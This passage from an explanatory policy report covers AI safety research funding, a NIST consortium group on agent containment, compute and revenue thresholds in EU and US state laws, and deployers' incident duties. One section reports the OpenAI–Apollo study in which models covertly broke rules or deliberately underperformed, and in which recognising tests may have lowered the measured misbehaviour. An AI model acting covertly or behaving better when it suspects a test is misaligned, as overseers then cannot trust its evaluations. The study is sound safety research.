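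The Consensus provides no research money and assigns no work to anyone. Its main use is to help funders choose projects and to show governments where rivals already agree. More research would not solve every problem on the list. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For sexual abuse images, they consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common safeguards.

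### Pooled funds

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* later announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and philanthropic funds.

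More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about one in 13 of the original applications, received grants averaging around £450,000. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the programme can also offer cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

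UK AISI sets two broad goals, described in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. One is to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to. The other is to design systems that don't try. Applicants propose their own ways of getting there, and the results are varied:

- Economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour. They are also looking at what changes when designers make a system deliberately forget things.
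- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an unusual optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let researchers predict what sort of model they will get.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

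A company that has to release a product next quarter would have little reason to pay for most of this work. Even if the projects succeed, it may take years before anyone can use the results in a frontier model.

The fund also shows how precarious such money is. UK AISI first said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026, then said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expects to run other academic grant schemes. A team that hired researchers for one project now has to look for other funding to keep them.

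Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a smaller industry fund, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners and a little over $10 million. It pays for independent research on frontier models, including ways for outsiders to evaluate them. The fund chose its latest grantees from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

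An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, first administered these grants. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page says the Forum has managed the money directly since then. The Forum is an industry association, so it now pays for independent scrutiny of the kind of models its members build. Grantees could still reach unwelcome conclusions, but those who want a second grant have a reason to word them tactfully. The Alignment Project also takes developers' money, but a government institute runs its grant competition, which gives grantees more distance from the companies.

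Both funds are tiny compared with developers' budgets. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and development. The Alignment Project's £27 million, or roughly $36 million, would have covered less than three days of that, and the AI Safety Fund less than one. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI's figure includes computing for its own safety research, and some research, such as mathematical work, may need little computing. But an outside team that wants to train its own large model to test an idea can't do it on a grant of £450,000.

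### A government consortium: NIST and its task group on agents

In 2023 NIST, the US standards agency, founded a consortium to work on measuring AI systems, and more than 280 organisations joined. It was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026, when NIST dropped "safety" from the name and widened the goals to include innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI. FedScoop described this as part of a trend away from safety. The emphasis did change, but NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security.

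Members of NIST's AI consortium contribute largely in kind. They offer expertise, products, data or models, and sign a research agreement with NIST, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. The agreement has to name every employee who takes part, even informally. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals can't join on their own behalf.

NIST chooses the subjects and divides the work among task groups. One group writes "zero drafts", preliminary versions of technical standards that private standards bodies then develop. Another prepares templates for documenting models and datasets. Early access to a draft standard may be worth more to a company than any research result, because the company can steer the standard towards its existing practices.

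Task Group 8, on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, is the group most relevant to the incidents of 2026. According to MeriTalk, NIST planned it for organisations that build or test highly capable agents on long tasks to discuss how to respond to incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the group's members then gave feedback on the October guidance that defined control incidents and near-misses. Companies with experience of escaped agents can tell officials which containment steps work in practice. But they also benefit from guidance that is easy to follow, and outsiders can't see which comments changed the text.

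The consortium's agreement limits what members can say about it in public to one set paragraph, and they have to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST has a good reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement, but these limits also seem to stop a member from explaining publicly why it disagreed with a draft.

### A study with an outside body: OpenAI and Apollo Research

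Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which now has evaluators inside OpenAI, worked together much more closely on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They wanted to know whether training can stop a model from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test.

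The researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with a method called deliberative alignment. The model learns written principles, here against deception and covert action, and practises reasoning about them before it acts. The researchers then ran the models through 26 kinds of test, with more than 180 simulated environments, that differed from the training tasks. This was a stricter check than repeating familiar tasks, where a model could do well by learning what its trainers wanted to see.

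The share of test runs with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such thoughts to the reasoning, and more common when they removed them. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

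Suppose, using invented figures, that a trained model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the runs it takes to be real. The measured rate would be 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%, while the rate in real use would be 4%, ten times higher. OpenAI later found models that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so awareness may not always make test results look too good. Still, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested.

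Neither organisation could easily have done this study alone. Apollo had no way to retrain OpenAI's models, and OpenAI benefited from working with specialists in deceptive behaviour who had no stake in the product. The two organisations also published a paper that reported both the good finding and the awkward one.

Work between a developer and an outside body often stays private. NIST (2026) describes agreements under which frontier developers give the US government's AI testing centre privileged access to models before and after release, and waive their terms of service so that the centre's staff can try to break the safeguards. In return, the centre confidentially shares its results with them to help improve the safeguards and the test methods. This can make a model safer, but other researchers can learn from it only if someone publishes the results.

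The table compares who controls the work in each of the four cases. A dash marks a term missing from the public descriptions.

| Case | Who sets the questions | Who owns the results | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Lead writers, steering committee and participants | There are no research results to own | The full text of both editions |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI sets goals; applicants propose projects | — | Names of the funded projects and the selection criteria |
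| NIST's consortium | NIST, through its task groups | — | What NIST publishes or clears |
| OpenAI–Apollo study | The two organisations together | OpenAI keeps the trained models; other terms — | A paper with the methods and results |

### Why developers keep safety research to themselves

Safety research often has commercial value. Customers hesitate to use agents they don't trust, and Casper and Mindermann call reliability and security concerns a leading bottleneck to adoption. A developer that finds a way to stop its agents from deleting the wrong files can sell more agents. Publishing the full method would help competitors catch up and might reveal how the company trains its models.

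Some findings could help people cause harm if published. If a researcher learns to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, a patch won't make it safe to publish the method, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Similarly, a study of how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon may have to identify the steps where the help mattered.

A developer may also fear for its reputation. OpenAI's study with Apollo found that one of its models acted covertly 13% of the time in tests, and a rival that never ran such tests has no such result to defend. Developers now face a legal risk too, since California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own research on how hard its more capable models are to supervise.

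A company that withholds a paper to avoid embarrassment can say it did so to prevent misuse, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the difference. In many cases, the company could publish the question, the method and the overall result, and show the dangerous details only to a government institute. If it refuses to do even that, fear of misuse is a less convincing explanation.

### What rivals can share at the least risk

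Casper and Mindermann use the phrase "areas of mutual interest" for research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves. Their examples are certain verification methods, risk management standards, evaluations, and carefully defined thresholds for unacceptable risk. They compare this sharing to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards.

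*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines the risks of cooperation between countries such as the United States and China. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other, for instance through access to its systems. The paper identifies verification and shared protocols as suitable areas for cooperation.

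Verification here means checking that somebody has kept a promise about AI, ideally without seeing their secrets. Suppose two countries agree on a limit to how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. The developer could keep a record of each training step and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the record. An inspector could later choose steps at random and repeat them on a secure computer. If the developer had falsified 2% of the steps and the inspector checked 100, the chance of catching at least one false step would be

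1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The method would barely help a rival build a better model, and both sides need to trust it, so they gain by developing it together. Making it work for a real training run is still a research problem. For example, the inspector must be able to repeat the steps exactly and must know that the developer has no second set of chips elsewhere.

Test methods are also fairly safe to share, as long as the partners leave out dangerous material. Two rivals can agree on how many attempts an agent gets, how to score refusals and how to look for signs that a model recognises a test, without exchanging questions about pathogens. The Consensus lists harder tests of hacking ability as a priority, but these are riskier to share because the people who write them need to know how to carry out advanced attacks.

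Training methods such as deliberative alignment are harder to classify. Users would be safer if every developer adopted a method that worked, but a more obedient model is also a better product, and a government might not want a rival's military to have one. OpenAI published its method anyway, which suggests that developers don't always put commercial advantage first.

### A CERN for AI

Some researchers want to build a large shared laboratory. Their usual model is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, where European states jointly pay for machines that none of them could easily afford alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses an "AI Safety Project" of this kind. It would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models, so that they could work on safety at a scale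 universities can't match.

Other versions would build models as well as study them. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European-led institution that would cost about €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. That is around a thousand times the funding of the Alignment Project, mostly because work at the frontier needs far more computing power. In February 2025, the European Commission also used the comparison with CERN for its planned €20 billion fund for very large computing centres. These centres would give European companies and scientists shared hardware to train models, so the fund is more an industrial policy than a safety programme.

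The most serious objection is that such a laboratory could speed up the race it was meant to make safer. Researchers can't study the dangers of the most capable models without having them. If the laboratory trained its own, it would add another frontier developer, and its staff would take what they learned to their next employers. Supporters can answer that a public laboratory would face less pressure to release products early. But governments that had paid €30 billion would expect something in return, and might well ask for economic benefits.

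A laboratory limited to safety could study models that companies had already built, and it would be much cheaper. To take invented figures, 500 researchers at £400,000 each a year, including overheads, plus £300 million a year for computing, would cost £500 million a year. That is still more than 18 times the total funding of the Alignment Project, but a group of governments could afford it. Ho and colleagues warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they have the most influence on new models, and that developers might refuse access to their models for fear of leaks.

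Governance could be slow, too. CERN's member states approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994, and it first circulated a beam in 2008. If an AI laboratory spent even three years negotiating its site, budget shares and membership, the technology would have changed greatly by the time the laboratory opened. The founders would also have to decide early whether to admit China. The laboratory couldn't build much trust between the two leading AI powers without China, but admitting China would make American developers even less willing to hand over their models.

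CERN's openness would also be hard to copy. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results and keeps it out of military work. A laboratory that studied whether models can help make weapons couldn't publish everything, and its findings would interest every member's armed forces. It might do better to start with verification and test methods, which its members could share without first agreeing on who may see the most dangerous results.

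## Do the rules weigh more heavily on smaller developers?

Small developers benefit most from shared tests because they can least afford to write their own. They could also be hurt most by legal duties that cost a start-up about as much as they cost OpenAI, such as writing a safety framework or testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. Lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have therefore tried to spare small firms the costliest duties, mostly by setting thresholds based on how much computation a developer used to train its model.

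### Where the thresholds lie

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk starting at 10^25 operations. Neither threshold depends on the developer's revenue.

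The three US states set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher figure, and add a revenue threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as one that trained a model above the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, uses the same two figures. Illinois's SB 315 does too, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a big company can't avoid the definition by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales.

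| Threshold | Where | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Modification using over one-third of the original model's training computation | EU | The same, limited to the modification; the systemic-risk duties too if the original model carries systemic risk |
| 10^25 operations | EU | Also testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security |
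| 10^26 operations | California, New York, Illinois | A basic transparency report, incident reports, and no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | California, New York, Illinois | Also a published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and regular reports on internal use; in Illinois, an annual independent audit |

The thresholds are easier to picture as training budgets. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, a run of 10^25 about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 about $140 million. These rough figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments.

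A frontier laboratory with $5 billion in revenue exceeds every threshold in the table. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations has only basic duties under EU law and none under the three state laws. But if its next model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, all the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to the start-up, even if its revenue is still only $50 million. Schwab and colleagues put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada below the American threshold of 10^26 operations, based on outside estimates of the computation the companies used.

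A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model usually stays below all the thresholds. Suppose it uses 10^21 operations to adapt an open model, originally trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, to legal work. EU guidelines would treat it as the model's developer only if it used more than 10^25 operations, ten thousand times as many. The state laws would probably not cover it either. SB 53 counts the original training run when defining a frontier model, but defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself used or intends to use.

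Under the EU guidelines, even a five-person software firm could have a developer's duties for a model it never trained. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out the use of its model there, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission regards the second company as the model's developer. A small firm therefore has reason to read the model's licence before launching in Europe.

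### What a fixed cost does

If a full compliance programme cost every developer $5 million a year (an invented figure), it would equal 10% of revenue at a company with $50 million in annual sales and 0.1% at one with $5 billion.

In reality, some of the cost would grow with the company. A developer with more users has more incidents to investigate, and one with more data centres has more to protect. If $2 million of the cost were fixed and the rest came to 0.06% of revenue, the large company would still pay $5 million, but the small one would pay about $2 million, or 4% of its revenue. As a share of revenue, that is still about 40 times what the large company would pay.

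The American revenue threshold limits the burden on smaller developers. A developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on the $5 million programme. Under an earlier draft of SB 53, which set the threshold at $100 million, a developer just past the threshold could have spent 5%. The EU has no equivalent limit for models with systemic risk, so the start-up with $50 million in revenue could have to spend 10% of it on the programme.

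The burden is also heavier in the EU relative to training costs. At the prices assumed above, $5 million would add about 36% to the cost of a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25, but less than 4% at the American threshold. A company that can raise $140 million for computing can probably find another $5 million, but one that has raised $14 million may not be able to.

Whether the $5 million is realistic depends on what a company would have done anyway. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but gave no figure for that burden. It also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring one costs them little extra, while a newcomer has to write its first. A useful cost estimate would count only this additional work, and would keep the duties for models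 separate from the AI Act's duties for high-risk products.

### What relief small firms get

Small developers of models with systemic risk have the same basic duties in the EU as large ones, but may get a simpler way to meet them. Samwald and colleagues write in the Code of Practice that simplified compliance should be possible for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. They give exemption from some reporting commitments as an example, but don't specify which ones in that passage, so a start-up can't budget for the savings in advance.

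Most small developers don't need the Code's safety chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Smaller signatories such as Pleias and LINAGORA mainly need the chapters on transparency and copyright, and the transparency chapter includes a ready-made form for documenting a model.

Developers of open models get further exemptions if their models carry no systemic risk. They don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative within it. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what data it was trained on.

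The conditions make this exemption hard to use for a company that needs income from its model. Under the guidelines, a developer that offers its model free to academics but charges businesses doesn't qualify. A licence that bans commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, also rules out the exemption. These are sensible ways for a start-up to earn money from an open model, so the exemption mainly helps developers with other funding.

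The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package known as the Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refers to the EU's definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and of small mid-caps. One amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on certain duties for high-risk AI systems if other product laws already offer equal or better protection. This could help a small manufacturer that puts AI in a machine, but it does not reduce a small developer's systemic-risk duties, which are in a different part of the Act.

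### Borrowing a larger firm's tests

A small company might save more through the Code's exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a large developer has released an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, completed the full risk assessment and reported the results to the AI Office. A smaller company trains the model further to improve its Polish and Czech, using 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $17 million at the prices assumed above. That is more than a third of the original computation, so the smaller company becomes the developer of a model with systemic risk.

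If the new model is no better than the original at biology or hacking, and the company knows of no new way for it to cause harm, the company could use the original as its reference and skip external tests for those risks, in effect relying on the large developer's testing. However, the Code requires the company to know the reference model well. It can learn a lot from an open model's weights, but it may also need the original developer's records of training and safety tests. A closed model would be much harder to use as a reference, because few companies would give a competitor that information. Samwald and colleagues encourage agreements to share information relevant to risk with licensees and downstream modifiers, which could solve the problem when the two firms aren't rivals.

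The smaller company would also inherit the larger one's mistakes. If the original tests missed a way to get instructions for a weapon, the new model probably has the same flaw. The language training could make the flaw worse, since a model that follows requests better in Polish also follows harmful ones better. English benchmarks might not show the change.

### The case that the rules protect incumbents

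People who object to fixed duties worry more about challengers to the established companies than about tiny firms. Unlike a company that fine-tunes an open model for lawyers, a company about to train its first frontier model is a threat to OpenAI, and the duties begin just as it starts to compete. The established companies already have safety teams, lawyers and several years of practice.

They have also influenced what the duties are. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and resembled existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. A law based on what the leading companies already do is cheap for them to follow. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission expressed a similar concern when he warned against companies that ask for regulation.

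France and Germany pushed the EU to raise its 10^25 threshold to help their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026. That month, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

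More models will also cross the American threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. If computing gets cheaper while the thresholds stay the same, rules written for a few very large developers will gradually apply to ordinary companies. In the US states, the revenue test would still protect smaller companies from the most expensive duties. In the EU, those companies would have to persuade the Commission that their models lack the abilities of the most advanced ones. The duties apply until the Commission agrees, so a start-up could end up paying both to comply and to make its case.

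For now, though, the state laws are weak evidence that incumbents have used regulation to keep others out. An Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers later raised it to $500 million and dropped mandatory audits to meet opponents' concerns, according to an Assembly analysis of the revised bill. Anthropic would gain from burdening its rivals, but the framework it proposed to legislators covers only the largest developers, according to CSIS.

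New York does the most to spare smaller frontier developers. They have to report critical safety incidents, but the amended RAISE Act's section on civil penalties names only large developers. Large developers also fund the office that enforces the law, in "pro rata shares", though the Act doesn't specify what the shares are based on. If five developers split a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million, which is 0.33% of a company's revenue if it brings in $600 million and 0.003% if it brings in $60 billion. Basing the shares on revenue would avoid this disparity, and the state could do so without changing anything else.

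Transparency rules can also help newcomers. A start-up can model its own safety framework on the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic have to publish. The California Legislature cites competition as one reason for greater transparency. The benefit is limited, because a framework describes what to test for but the start-up still has to run the tests.

The argument that regulation favors large, established developers is therefore stronger against the EU's rules than against the American ones. It would become much stronger if US lawmakers removed the revenue threshold, or if the EU kept its training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP for another five years.

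### The case that the thresholds leave a gap

Others think the rules already exempt too much. The California Legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical safety incidents with such models. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage encourages the same voluntary reporting, but New York's amended law doesn't.

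Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York needs to act on this now. They wrote their memo on the RAISE Act, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. Their main example is a University of Toronto experiment, which showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. The experiment shows that such an attack is possible with models outside a large developer's control, but not how likely criminals are to try one.

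Matias and Zhang mainly object that training computation is a poor guide to what an AI agent can do once someone connects it to a browser, a bank account or a computer's controls. They would base duties on how autonomously an agent acts, where people use it, and which tools it has. According to their summary, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded ones were for use in unconstrained environments.

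Open models cause a separate problem for incident reporting, because the developer usually can't see what goes wrong when people run a downloaded model on their own machines. By contrast, Anthropic can see at least some of what goes wrong when people use Claude through its servers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties along the whole supply chain, including for those who build on a model or put it to use. A law that covers only the developer would miss many incidents even if the model exceeded every threshold.

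(Their summary describes the RAISE Act as using cost thresholds and requiring regular audits, which matches an earlier version. The amended Act uses computation and revenue, and CSIS reports that it leaves outside evaluation optional. The change makes the gap they describe larger.)

New York's original text covered some cheap models, including those distilled from larger ones if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The amended text doesn't mention distillation. A company could now spend $10 million on copying most of a frontier model's abilities and have no duties under the Act, because it used far less than 10^26 operations. The amendment also replaced the computing-based definition of large developers with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

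The revenue test can miss a laboratory with rich investors and no product, which can train frontier models without ever earning $500 million. Under the state laws it would have only the basic duties. A company whose sales rise quickly would also have only those duties for a year or so, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add a spending test. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, its middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending, would cover roughly five companies and require continuing outside assessment.

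The EU's computation threshold for modified models misses the removal of safeguards from open models. Under the guidelines, a modifier should become the developer if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with one-third of the original model's training computation as an indicator. Someone can remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computation, and the result may be far more dangerous than the original. Meanwhile, a company that spends millions on teaching the same model medieval history could exceed the threshold without adding any danger. Because the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle treat someone who removes safeguards as a developer, but a person who uploads the modified model anonymously is unlikely to file a safety report.

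One reasonable argument for concentrating on frontier models is that dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the most expensive models and reach open-weight models some months later. Testing frontier models can therefore give governments warning of what cheaper models will soon be able to do. This helps only if somebody acts on the warning, for example by repairing software or tightening controls on dangerous biological materials before the cheaper models arrive. Testing frontier models doesn't help much with faults specific to a small model or to how somebody has connected it to tools.

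*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that governments be able to change both the metric and the cutoff. The revised SB 53 moved away from this advice by removing the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers and instead asking a state department for annual recommendations to the legislature. The EU has more flexibility because the European Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as carrying systemic risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel.

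Lowering the thresholds for everyone would be a poor way to close the gap. Training a model with 10^23 operations costs perhaps $140,000, so a $5 million safety programme would cost its developer about 36 times as much as the training. It makes more sense to give small developers a few inexpensive duties, such as reporting serious incidents, and to use designation for the occasional small model with dangerous abilities. Even these duties would need limits. If 1% of 200,000 agent tools each produced one report a year, an agency would have to read 2,000 reports, most from people with no safety staff to answer questions.

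### What shared tests and templates would change

Developers can split part of the fixed cost of testing by sharing tests. Suppose that a good test for help with biological weapons costs $2 million to design and $200,000 to run on a model. A small company with $50 million in revenue that does both alone pays $2.2 million, or 4.4% of its revenue. If ten developers split the design cost equally, each pays $400,000 in total, which is 0.8% of the small company's revenue. The large company saves the same amount, but this is a negligible share of its revenue. Sharing is voluntary under the Code, so a large developer may keep its tests to itself.

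There may not be enough to share yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. A frontier laboratory can assign researchers to invent these methods, which may then become the standard, while a start-up with the same duty has to guess what a regulator will accept or wait for the laboratory's methods. Governments that want to spare small firms should therefore publish usable tests before they enforce a duty to test.

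One incident report form could serve both California and New York, because their laws ask for the same four items. New York's law would also let the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard, as long as the developer sends it a copy. The EU's form would need more fields, because developers there have to explain the chain of events and later the cause.

IAPS's *Scaling Securely* describes a proposed common standard for reporting the risks of internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code. Suppose a developer writes a separate $50,000 report every quarter for each of the three regimes, at a cost of $600,000 a year. If it could instead write one report each quarter and adapt it for the other two regimes for $10,000 each, the total would fall to $280,000. But in the American states, only large developers have to submit these reports, so most of the savings there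 would go to companies that could already afford the separate reports. Smaller companies would benefit mainly in the EU.

A simple incident form would help small developers. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, together with strong rules on conflicts of interest, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They also note that no standards exist yet for describing or analysing an AI incident. Developers would still have to keep logs and investigate failures. But if a first report took an hour, a legislature could reasonably ask for one from start-ups and fine-tuners that currently have no duty to report under any of the three state laws.

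## What must deployers do, and what do they need from developers?

A short incident form would also help organisations that only use AI, because they often see the harm first. For example, a bank hears from the customer whose loan it wrongly refused, but it can't examine the model behind its software and doesn't know whether other banks have the same problem. The model's developer is better placed to find the cause but may never hear about the customer. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident can be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and software firms, so no single organisation sees all of them.

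EU law requires deployers to report incidents to the company that sold them the system, and it requires developers to document their models for companies that build on them. Neither duty requires the seller to pass incident reports on to the model's developer.

### What EU law requires of deployers

The AI Act's incident duties for deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what a system is used for. It includes systems used to assess whether a person is creditworthy, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A chatbot that only gives a bank's opening hours is not high-risk, even if it runs on a frontier model.

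The Act uses "provider" for both the company that sells a high-risk system and the developer of a model. "Supplier" is a clearer word for the seller, which is often a software firm that built the system on somebody else's model.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the legal text, contains the deployer's duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and monitor how it works
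- stop using the system if normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the supplier or distributor and the authority without undue delay
- tell the supplier immediately about a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authority
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell people when certain systems, including those for credit scoring, help to make decisions about them.

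The duty to warn about a danger is the closest thing in these rules to near-miss reporting, since it applies before anyone has been harmed. However, a deployer that gives a warning also has to switch the system off. A bank that uses the system for every loan therefore has a reason to conclude that the danger isn't serious enough to report.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the supplier doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the supplier's duties, including the report to the authority. The draft leaves open whether an automatic e-mail reply counts as an answer. The deployer can file the report, but it will struggle to fulfil the duty to investigate, because it usually can't see how the system works.

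A supplier normally has 15 days to report an incident, with shorter limits for deaths and disrupted infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* counts this time from when the supplier "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer's knowledge probably matters only when the deployer has to report in the supplier's place. If so, a deployer that is slow to tell the supplier about an incident delays the supplier's report without making it late. A strict reader could instead conclude that the supplier's time starts when the deployer notices the incident, even if the deployer doesn't tell the supplier.

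### The dates after the Omnibus

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. The table combines the new dates in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) with the existing date for model documentation.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' documentation for companies that build on their models |
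| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as machines |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define these systems start in December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 73 presumably has no practical effect before then.

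### What developers must tell the companies that build on their models

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model's developer to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. The documentation must let them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A bank that buys a finished assistant has no right to this documentation, so it depends on what its supplier passes on.

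The minimum contents, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, licence, size, architecture, accepted formats and information about its training data. The list doesn't include past incidents, known failures or a contact for reporting new ones. A developer could cover known failures under "limitations", but the list doesn't require specifics.

Developers that signed the Code of Practice must also publish a contact for documentation requests and provide the information within 14 days, as Kyrychenko and colleagues explain. That is fast enough for a software firm choosing a model, but too slow for a firm whose product has just started to malfunction.

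The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build on a model complain if the developer gives them no documentation, but it doesn't accept complaints from companies that only use the resulting product. A company must identify itself to complain, which could be awkward if it depends on the developer for its main product.

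Deployers can also become suppliers by accident. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose takes on the supplier's duties. This could happen to a bank whose staff start using an ordinary office assistant to score loan applications. The original supplier must then disclose known limitations and "failure modes" and give the bank technical access for testing. But the bank has all the duties and no right to this help if the supplier had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do with one sentence in its terms.

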